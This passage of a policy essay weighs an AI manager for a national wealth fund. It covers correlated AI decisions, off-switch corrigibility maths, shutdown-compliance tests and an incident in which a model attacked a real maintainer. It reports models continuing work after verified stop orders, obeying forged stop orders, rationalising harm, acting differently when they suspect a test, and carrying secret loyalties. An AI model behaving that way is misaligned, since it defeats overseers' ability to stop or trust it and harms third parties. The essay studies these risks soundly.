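Requiring ten different models might help less than it seems. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the rest. More capable models behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging these leftover trades over any number of models could not reduce their variation below about half that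 of a single model.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) calculates the effective number of independent decision-makers as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of managers and ρ is the average correlation between their decisions. If ρ is about 0.48, as the figures from Ross and colleagues imply, ten funds would act like 1.9 independent ones and a thousand funds like 2.1. This estimate is rough because it applies a correlation between trades to shareholder votes.

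Evidence on votes is more mixed. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati asked four chatbots how to vote in contested board elections from 2023 to 2025. Gemini sided with the company in 23 percent of them and Perplexity in 41 percent, and repeating the question changed a chatbot's answer at least once in 38 percent of contests. But all four sided with the company less often than the proxy adviser ISS, which did so 56 percent of the time. Ten funds using these models might disagree about a particular board and still, over thousands of elections, push companies in the same direction.

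Agreement among managers can benefit citizens, for example when ten managers all spot an incompetent director. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026) found that votes in line with its AI system's recommendations led to better company performance. The danger is that the managers may all make the same mistake. In a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues, prices followed true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when the researchers gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which understated the asset's value by 25 to 30 percent, pricing errors grew to five to seven times the baseline.

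Identical managers might also learn to keep prices high without communicating. In the experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical AI pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level, though less so when the agents differed in certain ways. Simply instructing the agents to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. Lawmakers could require that instruction, but the funds would still profit from high prices, so someone would have to check that their managers followed it.

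Shared rules can matter more than a shared model. In Kohli's simulation of AI advisers managing money for millions of clients, dividing the clients among more model providers did almost nothing to prevent mass selling, because the selling came from automatic rules that cut risk when markets fell. Varying those rules, spreading trades over several days and limiting how much the advisers could trade at once reduced the worst losses by 63 percent. Ten funds with ten different models could therefore still sell together if a regulator gave them all the same risk limit.

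### 340 million accounts

Parliament could go further and give each citizen a personal account with 176,000 dollars of shares. No manager would then have a large block of votes, but the citizens might not have much control either. An account spread over 500 companies would hold about 350 dollars of each. Even if one citizen's vote decided a question that raised a company's value by 1 percent, the citizen would gain only about 3.50 dollars. Levine (2026) similarly notes in *The AI Will Vote the Shares* that anyone with a diversified portfolio must vote on hundreds of questions a year, almost none of which matter to them financially.

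Tae, Callan and Donowitz, in *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments*, report that in 2025 individual investors voted 28 percent of their shares and institutions 76.6 percent. Suppose citizens owned 60 percent of the shares and voted at the individual rate, while the other owners, mostly institutions, voted at the institutional rate. Citizens would cast about 17 of every 100 possible votes and the other owners about 31, nearly two-thirds of the votes cast. Total turnout would be below half, too low for a valid meeting at most companies unless the law counted unvoted shares as present.

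An easier ballot would help only somewhat. Vanguard lets many of its index fund investors choose a voting policy from a short menu. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2 percent of eligible investors did so in Vanguard's pilot, although Vanguard (2025) expected to pass 10 percent among clients who hold the funds directly with the company. If 10 percent of citizens chose a policy and everyone else's shares were voted under a default policy, whoever wrote the default would control 54 percent of the votes in every large company.

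Fulay and colleagues suggest giving each investor a personal AI representative that learns their views, votes all their shares and explains its choices. They accept that the AI might represent some groups less accurately than others, and that people might stop paying attention. But most small owners don't vote, so a representative could well give them more influence than they have now. They also discuss assemblies of about 150 randomly chosen shareholders, who would study the issues and write voting guidelines, as a more deliberative way to represent small owners.

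Personal AI representatives bring back the problem of the shared model. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist's post on Free Systems, reports that the delegate voted as its owner would have until misleading text in a shareholder proposal changed its recommendation. The post warns of an "algorithmic oligopoly", in which about three systems cast most shareholder votes and companies write their proposals to suit them. Even if ownership were as dispersed as possible, the developers of those systems could have much of the single manager's power.

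Some small owners may also sell their shares to pay off debts or buy a house. A household of four would have about $706,000 of shares and an income of $28,200 a year. If a third of citizens sold to wealthy investors, private owners would end up with 60 percent of the votes, the share the fund had before. Trammell and Ho note that governments could restrict sales, and that Americans already may not borrow against their Social Security benefits. A rule that let people exchange one company's shares for another's but not spend the proceeds would preserve some freedom to leave a bad company.

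Personal accounts would also lose the advantages of scale. If a personal account returned half a percentage point less than the fund, its owner would lose about 880 dollars a year, as much as the example fund would lose per citizen to the wasteful manager that parliament hesitated to dismiss. Citizens could regain some of those advantages by pooling their accounts, but then somebody would have to manage the pool.

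For reasons like these, Trammell and Ho don't treat their ranking as strict. They think a democratically run state fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control over what companies do than scattered shares would. But that depends on democratic control, and an insulated fund could leave citizens with little more control than a basic income does, despite owning the companies on paper.

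### Switches

The switches at the top of the ranking are meant to replace the strike, because people who owned the machines could stop production by turning them off. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be extremely dangerous for critical infrastructure. They include it to show what tangible control over capital would look like.

If there were 340 million switches and one owner in 100,000 were malicious or had the switch stolen, about 3,400 pieces of equipment would be at risk, and some of them might run a power grid. Using a switch would also cost its owner income, so a poor household could least afford to carry out a threat to use it.

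Shared switches would be safer. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a version for countries that invest in an American AI company and fear that Washington might seize it. Each country would use a digital key to sign regular messages to the company's data centers, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. Stopping them would take two-thirds of the countries acting together. Most citizens don't vote their shares, so if they held the keys, the data centers might shut down because people forgot to send the message. Letting the machines run until enough owners told them to stop would prevent accidental shutdowns, but the owners would again have to organize.

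### Keeping the government from becoming an owner

Dividing the shares among citizens would still leave the government with voters who lived on company profits. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, published ten days before Senator Sanders introduced his bill, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) respond to the essay in which he proposed it. They share the senator's goals and don't oppose a public fund outright, but they think public ownership would give the government a reason to weaken regulation, tolerate the exploitation of workers and suppress competition. If the chipmaker Nvidia's value rose from 5 to 10 trillion dollars, for example, the public stake would double too, so the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They suspect AI billionaires are open to the idea because the billionaires expect to get back more in favorable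 policy than they give up in shares.

Critics of a single fund cite Norway, whose fund owns shares in oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them greener. They add that the government's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. The example is weaker than it looks, because the fund's stakes are too small to control any company, and Norway would depend on oil revenue even if the fund owned no oil shares. The critics make a similar complaint about American public pension funds, arguing that the duty to earn returns overrides any intention to use shareholder votes for the public good.

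They would separate the two goals that the senator combines. Taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on data centers' energy use, would share the wealth. A "public option", meaning AI models that public institutions build and run, would force private companies to offer something at least as good. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model that performs far worse than the best commercial ones but is more transparent. A government that relies on taxing data centers would still have some conflict of interest, because it gains when they grow, but it wouldn't also elect the companies' directors.

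Bostrom worries instead that one government might take control of AGI. He wants private companies to develop it, with shares open to investors worldwide and with laws, treaties and data centers in several countries to make expropriation difficult. Governments would still regulate the companies. He expects investors, including political and business elites at home and abroad, to defend the companies' property rights because their own money would be at stake. He also sees a safeguard in the "dual veto", his term for the company and the government both having significant power over the project.

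He argues that this would spread ownership more equally than nationalization would. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone owns the same amount to nearly 1 when one person owns everything. He puts it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership. For a project owned equally by all Americans and only by them, it would be 0.96, because 95.8 percent of the world's people would own nothing. Within one country, however, an equal national fund would be more equal than stock ownership. Its coefficient among citizens would be 0, whereas by his figures the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of public equities. A household that had lost its wages and owned no shares would get nothing from his model except through taxes, charity or an institution that bought shares on its behalf.

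Private ownership would not necessarily disperse the votes either. Bostrom acknowledges that the three big index fund companies control many votes, and compares their clients to citizens who elect representatives. He takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several, and a single company would concentrate power even if it had a million shareholders.

A state fund that takes orders from ministers would remove his dual veto, because the same government would own the companies and regulate them. An insulated AI manager might partly restore it, since the manager would elect the boards and the government would write the rules. This arrangement would protect citizens only while the government was willing to enforce rules that cut their dividends.

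## Whether an AI manager would accept correction

Whether a parliament keeps one fund or splits it into ten, it will sometimes want to change a manager's mandate or replace the manager. People who trust an insulated AI manager expect it to yield when the proper authorities do this, and people who fear one think it might not. Parliament may be unable to correct a manager that resists, while with one that yields, the main remaining danger is that parliament won't dare to try.

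### Why a machine might keep its off switch

A system with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself, because it can't reach the goal once it has stopped. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how a machine could have a reason to keep its off switch working. In the game, the machine tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. The person knows what the plan is worth, but the machine can only estimate it.

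Suppose the AI manager plans to merge two of the fund's companies. It sees a 60 percent chance that citizens gain 10 billion dollars and a 40 percent chance that they lose 10 billion. If it goes ahead alone, citizens gain 2 billion on average. If it waits for overseers who never make mistakes, they approve the merger only when it would help, and the average gain is 6 billion. A manager that cares only about citizens therefore does better by waiting, and disabling the switch that lets them stop it would work against its own goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any plan, provided that the overseer always decides correctly and the machine thinks the plan could turn out either way.

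Real overseers make mistakes. If they judge wrongly with probability p, they approve a good merger with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p. The average gain from waiting is then 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p, or 6 − 10p billion dollars. With an error rate of 10 percent, waiting yields 5 billion. At 40 percent it yields 2 billion, the same as acting alone. Above 40 percent, the manager would, by its own estimate, serve citizens better if it ignored the overseers.

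When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the manager should wait only if its overseers are less likely to be wrong than it is. A manager that was 95 percent sure of the merger would accept an error rate of no more than 5 percent from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. A system that invested far better than any minister might likewise have little reason to wait for parliament.

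### A manager trained to distrust politicians

The general result makes the problem clearer. When the machine's estimate of a plan's worth follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess, and E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to approve a plan as its true worth rises. A machine with more doubt has a larger σ² and gains more from asking. But if approval has nothing to do with a plan's worth, E[π′] is zero and only the loss remains.

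Under political capture, approval of a plan has little to do with its worth to citizens. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't discuss governments, but their formula supports the inference that a manager built to regard political orders as corrupt has less reason to accept legitimate ones. If its training leads it to expect that half of all political interventions are wrong, then in the merger example waiting yields 1 billion dollars and acting alone yields 2 billion. The manager would ignore a new parliament's honest order to stop the merger for the citizens' sake, without any desire for power.

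A careful developer would train the manager to trust some orders more than others. The manager might expect an act of parliament passed after public debate to be wrong 5 percent of the time, and a private call from the president's office to be wrong 60 percent of the time. Waiting for parliament would then yield 5.5 billion dollars on average and waiting for the president would yield nothing, so the manager would wait for parliament and ignore the president. But the manager itself would judge which orders to trust, and some cases would be hard. Such a manager running Norway's fund when parliament had the ethical rules rewritten would have had to side with either parliament or the critics.

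In the game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. A manager that elects the boards of most large companies would have many other sources. The game also has only one person, whereas a parliament, a commission and a court might send the manager conflicting orders.

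A machine that is less confident in its own judgment than the evidence warrants achieves less. The loss grows with the number of options it has, and the example fund's manager would have an enormous number. If a ministry chose among developers by comparing their systems' returns, it would tend to pick a confident system, which would also be harder to correct.

### Obedience to a procedure

Engineers could instead build a manager that obeys every order that comes through a defined procedure and ignores all others, whatever it thinks of their content. It would obey an act of parliament that the speaker had signed with an official digital key, for example, but not a president's phone call. Outsiders could also check whether the manager had obeyed without knowing its opinion of politicians.

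The weakness is that a faction could capture the procedure, approve only plans that hurt citizens and block the rest. In the merger example p is then 1, and the average result is a loss of 4 billion dollars, which is 6 billion worse than if the manager had acted alone. Faultless overseers would have improved on acting alone by 4 billion, so obeying gives a better average result than acting alone as long as the chance of capture is below 40 percent. This calculation assumes that the manager's own estimate of the merger is accurate. If the manager overrates its plans, which is when it most needs correcting, obedience is worth more than calculated here.

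*Slaughter* probably allows a president to replace a fund's commissioners. The president could then have the new commissioners sign any order, and their signatures would be genuine. Better cryptography wouldn't prevent this, because the new commissioners would be the lawful keyholders.

Designers could ask the manager to obey orders to stop more readily than orders to act, since stopping usually does less harm. This rule would help less with the example fund than with most machines, because withholding the fund's votes would protect the current directors.

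### When someone tells a model to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested something close to this procedure on seven recent models from American and Chinese developers. They took recordings of AI agents working on software, inserted a stop order partway through each one, and noted how the model under test responded. The model could check the order's digital signature to find out whether it came from its trusted operator. Each model faced 9,000 tests, one for each combination of 150 tasks, six versions of the order and ten points of interruption.

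The models usually stopped, but they failed to in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent in sessions recorded by real developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had failure rates of at most 0.3 percent in all three settings. Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, had a failure rate of 11.7 percent in one of them.

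The failures were rare, but 61 percent of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. Some models put the task first. One responded to a verified shutdown order by asking for a delay, because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". When told that its budget was almost gone and that it must stop, the same model decided to work faster. A tendency to finish the job first would be a bigger problem in a fund, because a fund manager's job has no end point.

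Biyani and colleagues also ran the orders as plain text, with no signature to check. On the harder programming tasks, Fable 5 then failed 23 percent of the time, compared with zero when it could verify the order, and Qwen failed 47.5 percent of the time. In 77 percent of these failures, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. A parliament therefore could not rely on its AI manager to announce a refusal, because the manager might just keep voting.

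Some models also made the opposite mistake and obeyed forged orders. The researchers hid a false order to stop in files that the models read during their tasks, 32 times for each model, and repeated the test without a signature check. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times, Fable 5 once and Qwen never. Several of the models that obeyed genuine orders most readily were also the easiest to fool. For a fund, the forgery might be a notice in a company's annual report that the overseers have suspended voting there. A signature check seems to remove much of the trade-off between obeying genuine orders and resisting forged ones, which is a reason to prefer a manager that obeys a procedure. None of the tests included a corrupt order with a genuine signature.

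### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could solve a security puzzle on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the task that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute learned of the problem when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, and it found that no real-world harm resulted.

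Nobody had told Mythos 5 to leave the maintainer alone, so the incident is evidence more about limits than about correction. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would change course. They resumed the task in a simulation, from just before the attack, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 carried on in all 25 runs. When the summary also told it not to attack, it carried on in 3 of 25.

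An explicit prohibition worked 22 times out of 25, while facts alone never worked. The researchers placed the prohibition only in the model's notes, so a direct order from the operator might work even better. If a fund's AI manager behaved the same way, a parliament would achieve more by forbidding a merger than by explaining why it would hurt citizens, though even the prohibition would sometimes fail.

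When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person, then attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Five of the six other models compared did the same in at least some versions of the scenario. A parliamentary committee could therefore ask an AI manager whether it would respect a new limit, get a convincing yes, and learn little about how the manager would act.

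Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all supported the conclusion that the person was part of the simulation and so a fair target. They hypothesize that training favored models whose conclusions let them finish their tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training that could confirm this. An AI fund manager with the same habit would read an ambiguous limit in whichever way allowed the trade it had planned. Its written reasoning would then make the trade look proper, which could mislead anyone monitoring it. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents for this reason.

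A smaller case, which happened outside any test, more closely resembles a dispute between an AI agent and an overseer. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and the maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision, as Anthropic recounts in its summer 2026 research on agent misconduct.

### Newer models

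Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security puzzles in which a model could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 did so in 1 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none of its 300 runs.

Other searches have found little. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. An earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models safety research to do and found no confirmed sabotage. Two of the models often refused the work, but an overseer can at least see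 an open refusal.

The improvement in Anthropic's models is hard to interpret, because the newer ones also realized more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behavior and how much from better recognition of tests. Newer models aren't always better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, tested before its public release, attacked more often than both earlier models. But in 89 percent of runs Astra said that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought they were real.

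Developers' tests before release can miss this behavior. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behavior roughly comparable to that of an older model, Opus 4.8, but in AISI's scenarios Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, against 8 percent for Opus 4.8. Most of Opus 4.8's runs ended early because it ran out of working memory, so its true rate may be higher. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low instead of very low, because the incidents had made the company less certain.

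### A permanent manager

All these tests involved software or security work. Norway's fund can't yet provide better evidence, because people still made its investment decisions in March 2026.

A permanent manager would also face far more decisions than any test contains. Even 300 test runs without a failure can't rule out a true failure rate of just under 1 percent. Suppose the example fund's manager makes a million decisions a year, one in a hundred offers some advantage for breaking a limit, and the manager breaks the limit in half a percent of those cases. It would break its limits about 50 times a year, and a test of 300 runs would have more than a one in five chance of finding no violations.

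An AI manager could also change over time. An AI agent on a long task periodically summarizes its past work and continues from the summary. In the July incident, Mythos 5's summaries described real people as simulated characters, and as the task went on, the model became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. That happened within one task, whereas an AI managing a fund for twenty years would rely on summaries of summaries. If it misread its mandate in the third year, it could take that misreading for granted by the tenth.

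Biyani and colleagues point to a larger gap in their tests, which measured whether a model obeys an order to stop but not whether it tries to prevent anyone from giving the order. A system that persuaded its operator never to shut it down would get a perfect score. The example fund's manager might not need to persuade anyone, because a parliament that feared for its citizens' dividends would already be unwilling to shut it down. The tests also gave the models goals through their instructions, and models that had picked up hidden goals in training might resist more.

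### The company behind the system

Parliament could correct the manager, but the developer could also change the system's behavior without a new law, and perhaps without anyone outside the company noticing. When Anthropic found shortcomings in how its models handled some areas of child safety, it addressed most of them by updating the standing instructions for its chat service, and left changes in training for later releases. A developer with the same access to a fund's manager could change its voting behavior overnight.

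Updating an AI model can change its conduct a great deal. The rate of attempted attacks fell from 60 percent with Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent with Mythos 5.1, and rose from 7 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 32 percent with GPT-6 Astra. A parliament that had tested and approved one version of its manager would in effect have a different manager after the next update. If it forbade updates, the developer couldn't repair faults like the ones AISI found.

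Some changes could be unintended. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a scoring guide for judging whether fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) has made a model resist shutdown. A developer could also change the system on purpose, and the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups warns of secret loyalties, which make a system covertly serve whoever built it. Suppose the developer trained the manager to choose, among equally good investments, companies that buy the developer's products. If this affected only 0.1 percent of the example fund, it would direct 60 billion dollars to those companies. Overseers would find no shortfall in returns, because the investments would be equally good.

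Whoever runs the computers can stop the manager at any moment. Parliament might hesitate to shut it down, but a hosting company in a contract dispute might not, and a foreign government could order a company on its territory to do so. The state could avoid this by keeping a copy of the system on its own machines, but then the officials in charge of the copy could retrain it, and the fund would again be open to political capture.

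If the AI's developer is one of the country's large companies, the example fund holds 60 percent of its votes, so the manager, unlike an ordinary customer, elects the directors of the company that trains it. Executives who wanted to keep their jobs could train the manager to support a friendly board, and that board would have good reason to leave the training unchanged. Both would then be hard to remove, even if the manager never refused an order from anyone entitled to give one. Parliament could let somebody else vote the fund's shares in the developer. It would have to do the same for the companies that host the system, and arguably for the chipmakers and power companies they depend on, because the manager would otherwise elect their directors too.

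## How long each kind of failure would last

In any one year, a president who had captured the fund and an AI manager that parliament dared not dismiss might do similar damage. But if the president were gone within ten years and the AI manager stayed for a hundred, the AI manager would be far worse. There is some evidence about how capture ends, because Malaysia has removed a government that plundered its state fund, but no country has had to remove an entrenched AI manager.

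### How Malaysia got rid of Najib

Najib Razak became Malaysia's prime minister in 2009, the year the state investment fund 1MDB began, and he was also finance minister. A judge later found that he was the fund's de facto decision maker (JURIST, *Former Malaysia Prime Minister Najib Razak convicted over 1MDB corruption scandal*). *Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Vittori and Kumar, 2024) puts the amount diverted at 4.5 billion dollars, of which more than 1 billion reached Najib's bank accounts. US prosecutors alleged that the group used false documents and shell companies to move the money through several countries. The money paid for a jet, paintings by Van Gogh and Monet, and the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*.

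Malaysia's own institutions failed at first. In July 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that huge sums had gone into Najib's accounts. Najib replaced the attorney general that month, and the new one cleared him the following January. The US Justice Department kept investigating, because the money had passed through American banks and bought American property, and in July 2016 it described the scheme in court filings. Najib stayed in office until May 2018, when his coalition lost a national election for the first time since independence in 1957. Prosecutors charged him within two months.

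Punishing him took much longer. In July 2020 a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison over money from SRC International, a former 1MDB subsidiary, and he lost his last appeal in August 2022 (Fortune, 2022). In December 2025 another court added 15 years and about 3.3 billion dollars in fines and forfeited assets (PBS, *Malaysian court sentences ex-Prime Minister Razak to 15 years and big fine*, 2025).

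Neither case is quite over. The authorities have shortened the first prison sentence, and a court will rule in January on the Malaysian Bar's attempt to challenge that (The Star's *Jan 7 set for decision on Malaysian Bar's appeal* (2026)). On 2 December 2026 Najib got another 90 days to file his appeal in the main case (Free Malaysia Today's *Najib peroleh lanjutan 90 hari untuk fail petisyen rayuan kes 1MDB* (2026)). The financier Jho Low, his partner in the scheme, was still a fugitive in October (AsiaOne's *Court of Appeal revives 1MDB bid to challenge US$3.7b judgment* (2026)). Much of the money Malaysia recovered came from Goldman Sachs, which had raised funds for 1MDB. The bank agreed to a 3.9 billion dollar settlement, including 2.5 billion in cash (Fortune 2020).

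So the remedy was slow and partial, and it depended on several institutions working. Foreign reporters and prosecutors kept pursuing the case after the attorney general closed it. Officials counted the votes accurately enough for the government to lose, and judges were willing to convict a former prime minister.

### If the fund had paid everyone's income

Malaysians could vote against Najib without risking their wages, because most people's income didn't come from 1MDB. The thefts came to roughly 145 dollars per person. In the example fund, an incumbent could warn that a change of government might interrupt payments. But people who lived on the fund would watch it much more closely than Malaysians watched 1MDB. They would notice a missing dividend at once, though probably not a gradual replacement of company directors.

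Foreign prosecutors would have a weaker basis for a case against a president who used a domestic fund to put allies on company boards. They could pursue the 1MDB case because the thieves sent money abroad, but this president would never need to, and the appointments might not even be a crime at home. Foreign governments don't always help, either. Vittori and Kumar describe how China increased its influence in Malaysia by using Najib's need to resolve the scandal and pay for his re-election campaign.

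The press would be weaker too, since the fund would elect the boards of the large domestic media companies, although it couldn't silence a foreign newspaper. Reporters also need sources. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A veil of opacity leaves Sovereign Wealth Funds susceptible to corruption* notes that leaked documents exposed abuses at the Angolan and Libyan state funds. If AI staff loyal to one leader ran the fund, fewer people would have anything to leak.

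Angola and Turkey suggest that a captured fund usually stays captured as long as the same government is in power. An Angolan president put his son in charge of the country's fund, and an asset manager who was the son's business partner drained billions from it. The fund adopted reforms after a new president took office. According to Vittori and Kumar, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has used the Turkish fund since 2016 to reward clients and settle political scores. He is still in power.

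### How often democracies recover

If capture lasts as long as the government behind it, research on how countries recover from democratic decline gives a rough idea of how long that would be. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores every country from 0 to 1 on how free its elections, speech and political organizations are. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts a decline when the score falls by at least 0.10 over an episode, and counts it as reversed if a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the decline's end. For example, Argentina's score fell from 0.52 to 0.10 after a coup in 1966 and had risen to 0.57 by 1974.

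Of the 204 declines in democracy that ended between 1900 and 2022, countries reversed 98, or 48 percent. Since the mid-1990s they have reversed 32 of 46. In 93 percent of the reversals, the country regained roughly its old democracy score or a better one. The average episode lasted nine years from the start of the decline to the end of the recovery, with about three years of decline, more than two at the bottom and nearly four of recovery.

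These figures make recovery look easier than it is. More than half of the reversals began in countries that were already autocracies, so "restored" can mean a return to a milder dictatorship. The nine-year average also leaves out every country that didn't recover. According to a 2025 V-Dem policy brief, no democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, has returned to its previous level after a decline that lasted more than ten years.

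Recoveries also tend not to last. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, examined 21 countries that returned to democracy after 1994. Only Mali and Malawi held the level they had regained for five years, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth. The test is strict, since a country can slip a little and still be much freer than it was at its worst. But the paper's explanations apply well beyond the countries that collapsed. Loyalists of the old government stay in office and block reforms, and new leaders often like the extra powers they inherit. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 44 countries in decline and only ten reversing one. Zambia, one of the ten, is already slipping back.

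None of these countries paid its whole population from one fund. 80,000 Hours expects that people who used AI to concentrate power would also use it to keep that power. If so, capture of the example fund would probably last longer than the historical record suggests.

### How long an AI manager could last

There is no historical record of AI managers failing, so any estimate of how long such a failure would last has to rest on argument. One argument that it would last longer than a captured government is that an AI manager wouldn't die. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975, and Spaniards voted in a free election less than two years later. An AI manager also wouldn't face elections or leave rival heirs to fight over the succession, and it might shape its successor. 80,000 Hours warns that AI systems with secret loyalties could pass them on to later generations. A fund manager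 that helped train or choose its replacement could pass on a mistaken reading of its mandate in the same way, without any secret plan.

The opposite argument is that AI models don't last long. Mythos 5, the model that AISI tested in July 2026, had a successor before the end of the year. A fund that kept one model for 20 years would be using badly outdated software, so somebody would have to replace it, and each replacement would be a chance to correct mistakes. The manager would also have no army or political party. Najib still had a party while in prison, and *Malaysia* (Connor and Janjevic, 2025) expected his second conviction to shake the governing coalition. If parliament ordered an AI manager to stop, police and courts could enforce the order, and the tests so far suggest that most models would obey.

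Both arguments seem right, but one is about the model and the other is about the institution around it. Any one model would probably be in use for a few years. The mandate, the legal protections and the contract with the developer could last much longer, just as the Federal Reserve has outlived its founders. Replacing the model would shorten a failure only if someone outside the arrangement chose the new model and checked what it had inherited.

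The manager's lack of followers may not help parliament much either, because citizens could fear a missed payment without feeling any loyalty to the software. So how long a failure lasts depends mostly on how willing parliament is to act. If parliament had a 10 percent chance of replacing a bad manager each year, the failure would last ten years on average, compared with a hundred years if the chance were 1 percent.

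### A break-even comparison

Suppose politicians have a 20 percent chance each decade of capturing an uninsulated fund, and a capture lasts 10 years. Each decade of operation then adds 2 expected years of harm (0.20 × 10). If an insulated AI manager has only a 2 percent chance each decade of going wrong and becoming entrenched, but then stays for 100 years, each decade also adds 2 expected years of harm (0.02 × 100). If both failures do the same harm per year, the two risks are equally bad, even though political capture is ten times as likely.

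All of these numbers are invented, so it is more useful to see how the answer changes when they do.

| Assumption changed | Expected years of harm from capture | Expected years of harm from the AI manager |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Chance of capture is 10 percent | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Half of captures last 9 years and half last 40 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Chance of an entrenched manager is 1 percent | 2.0 | 1.0 |
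| An entrenched manager lasts 10 years | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| An entrenched manager lasts 500 years | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The third row is probably closer to the evidence on democratic decline than the first, since about half of the declines were not quickly reversed. In that row, capture looks considerably worse. But the result depends most on how long a bad manager stays. If parliament could remove one within ten years, an insulated manager would be the better choice unless its chance of failure exceeded 20 percent a decade. If a bad manager stayed for 500 years, that threshold would fall to 0.4 percent. No test of an AI system could show that its risk over a decade was that low, but lawmakers can influence how long a failure lasts.

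Assuming equal harm in every year also understates the harm of a long failure, because losses compound. Suppose the example fund earns 4.3 percent a year and pays out 4 percent, and a bad manager wastes 0.5 percent of it every year. After ten years, each citizen's payout would be about 350 dollars a year smaller than it should be. After a hundred years, the gap would be about 3,700 dollars a year. Some people would say that harm a century away should count for less. If they discounted it by 3 percent a year, a hundred years of equal harm would count as about 32 years and ten years as about 8.5, and capture would look 2.7 times as bad as the entrenched manager.

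Lost money is also only part of the harm. A government that used the fund to punish its critics could do more damage in one year than a wasteful manager would in several. If such misuse were three times as harmful as waste, the AI manager would need a 6 percent chance of failure per decade to be as bad.

### When a captor inherits the insulation

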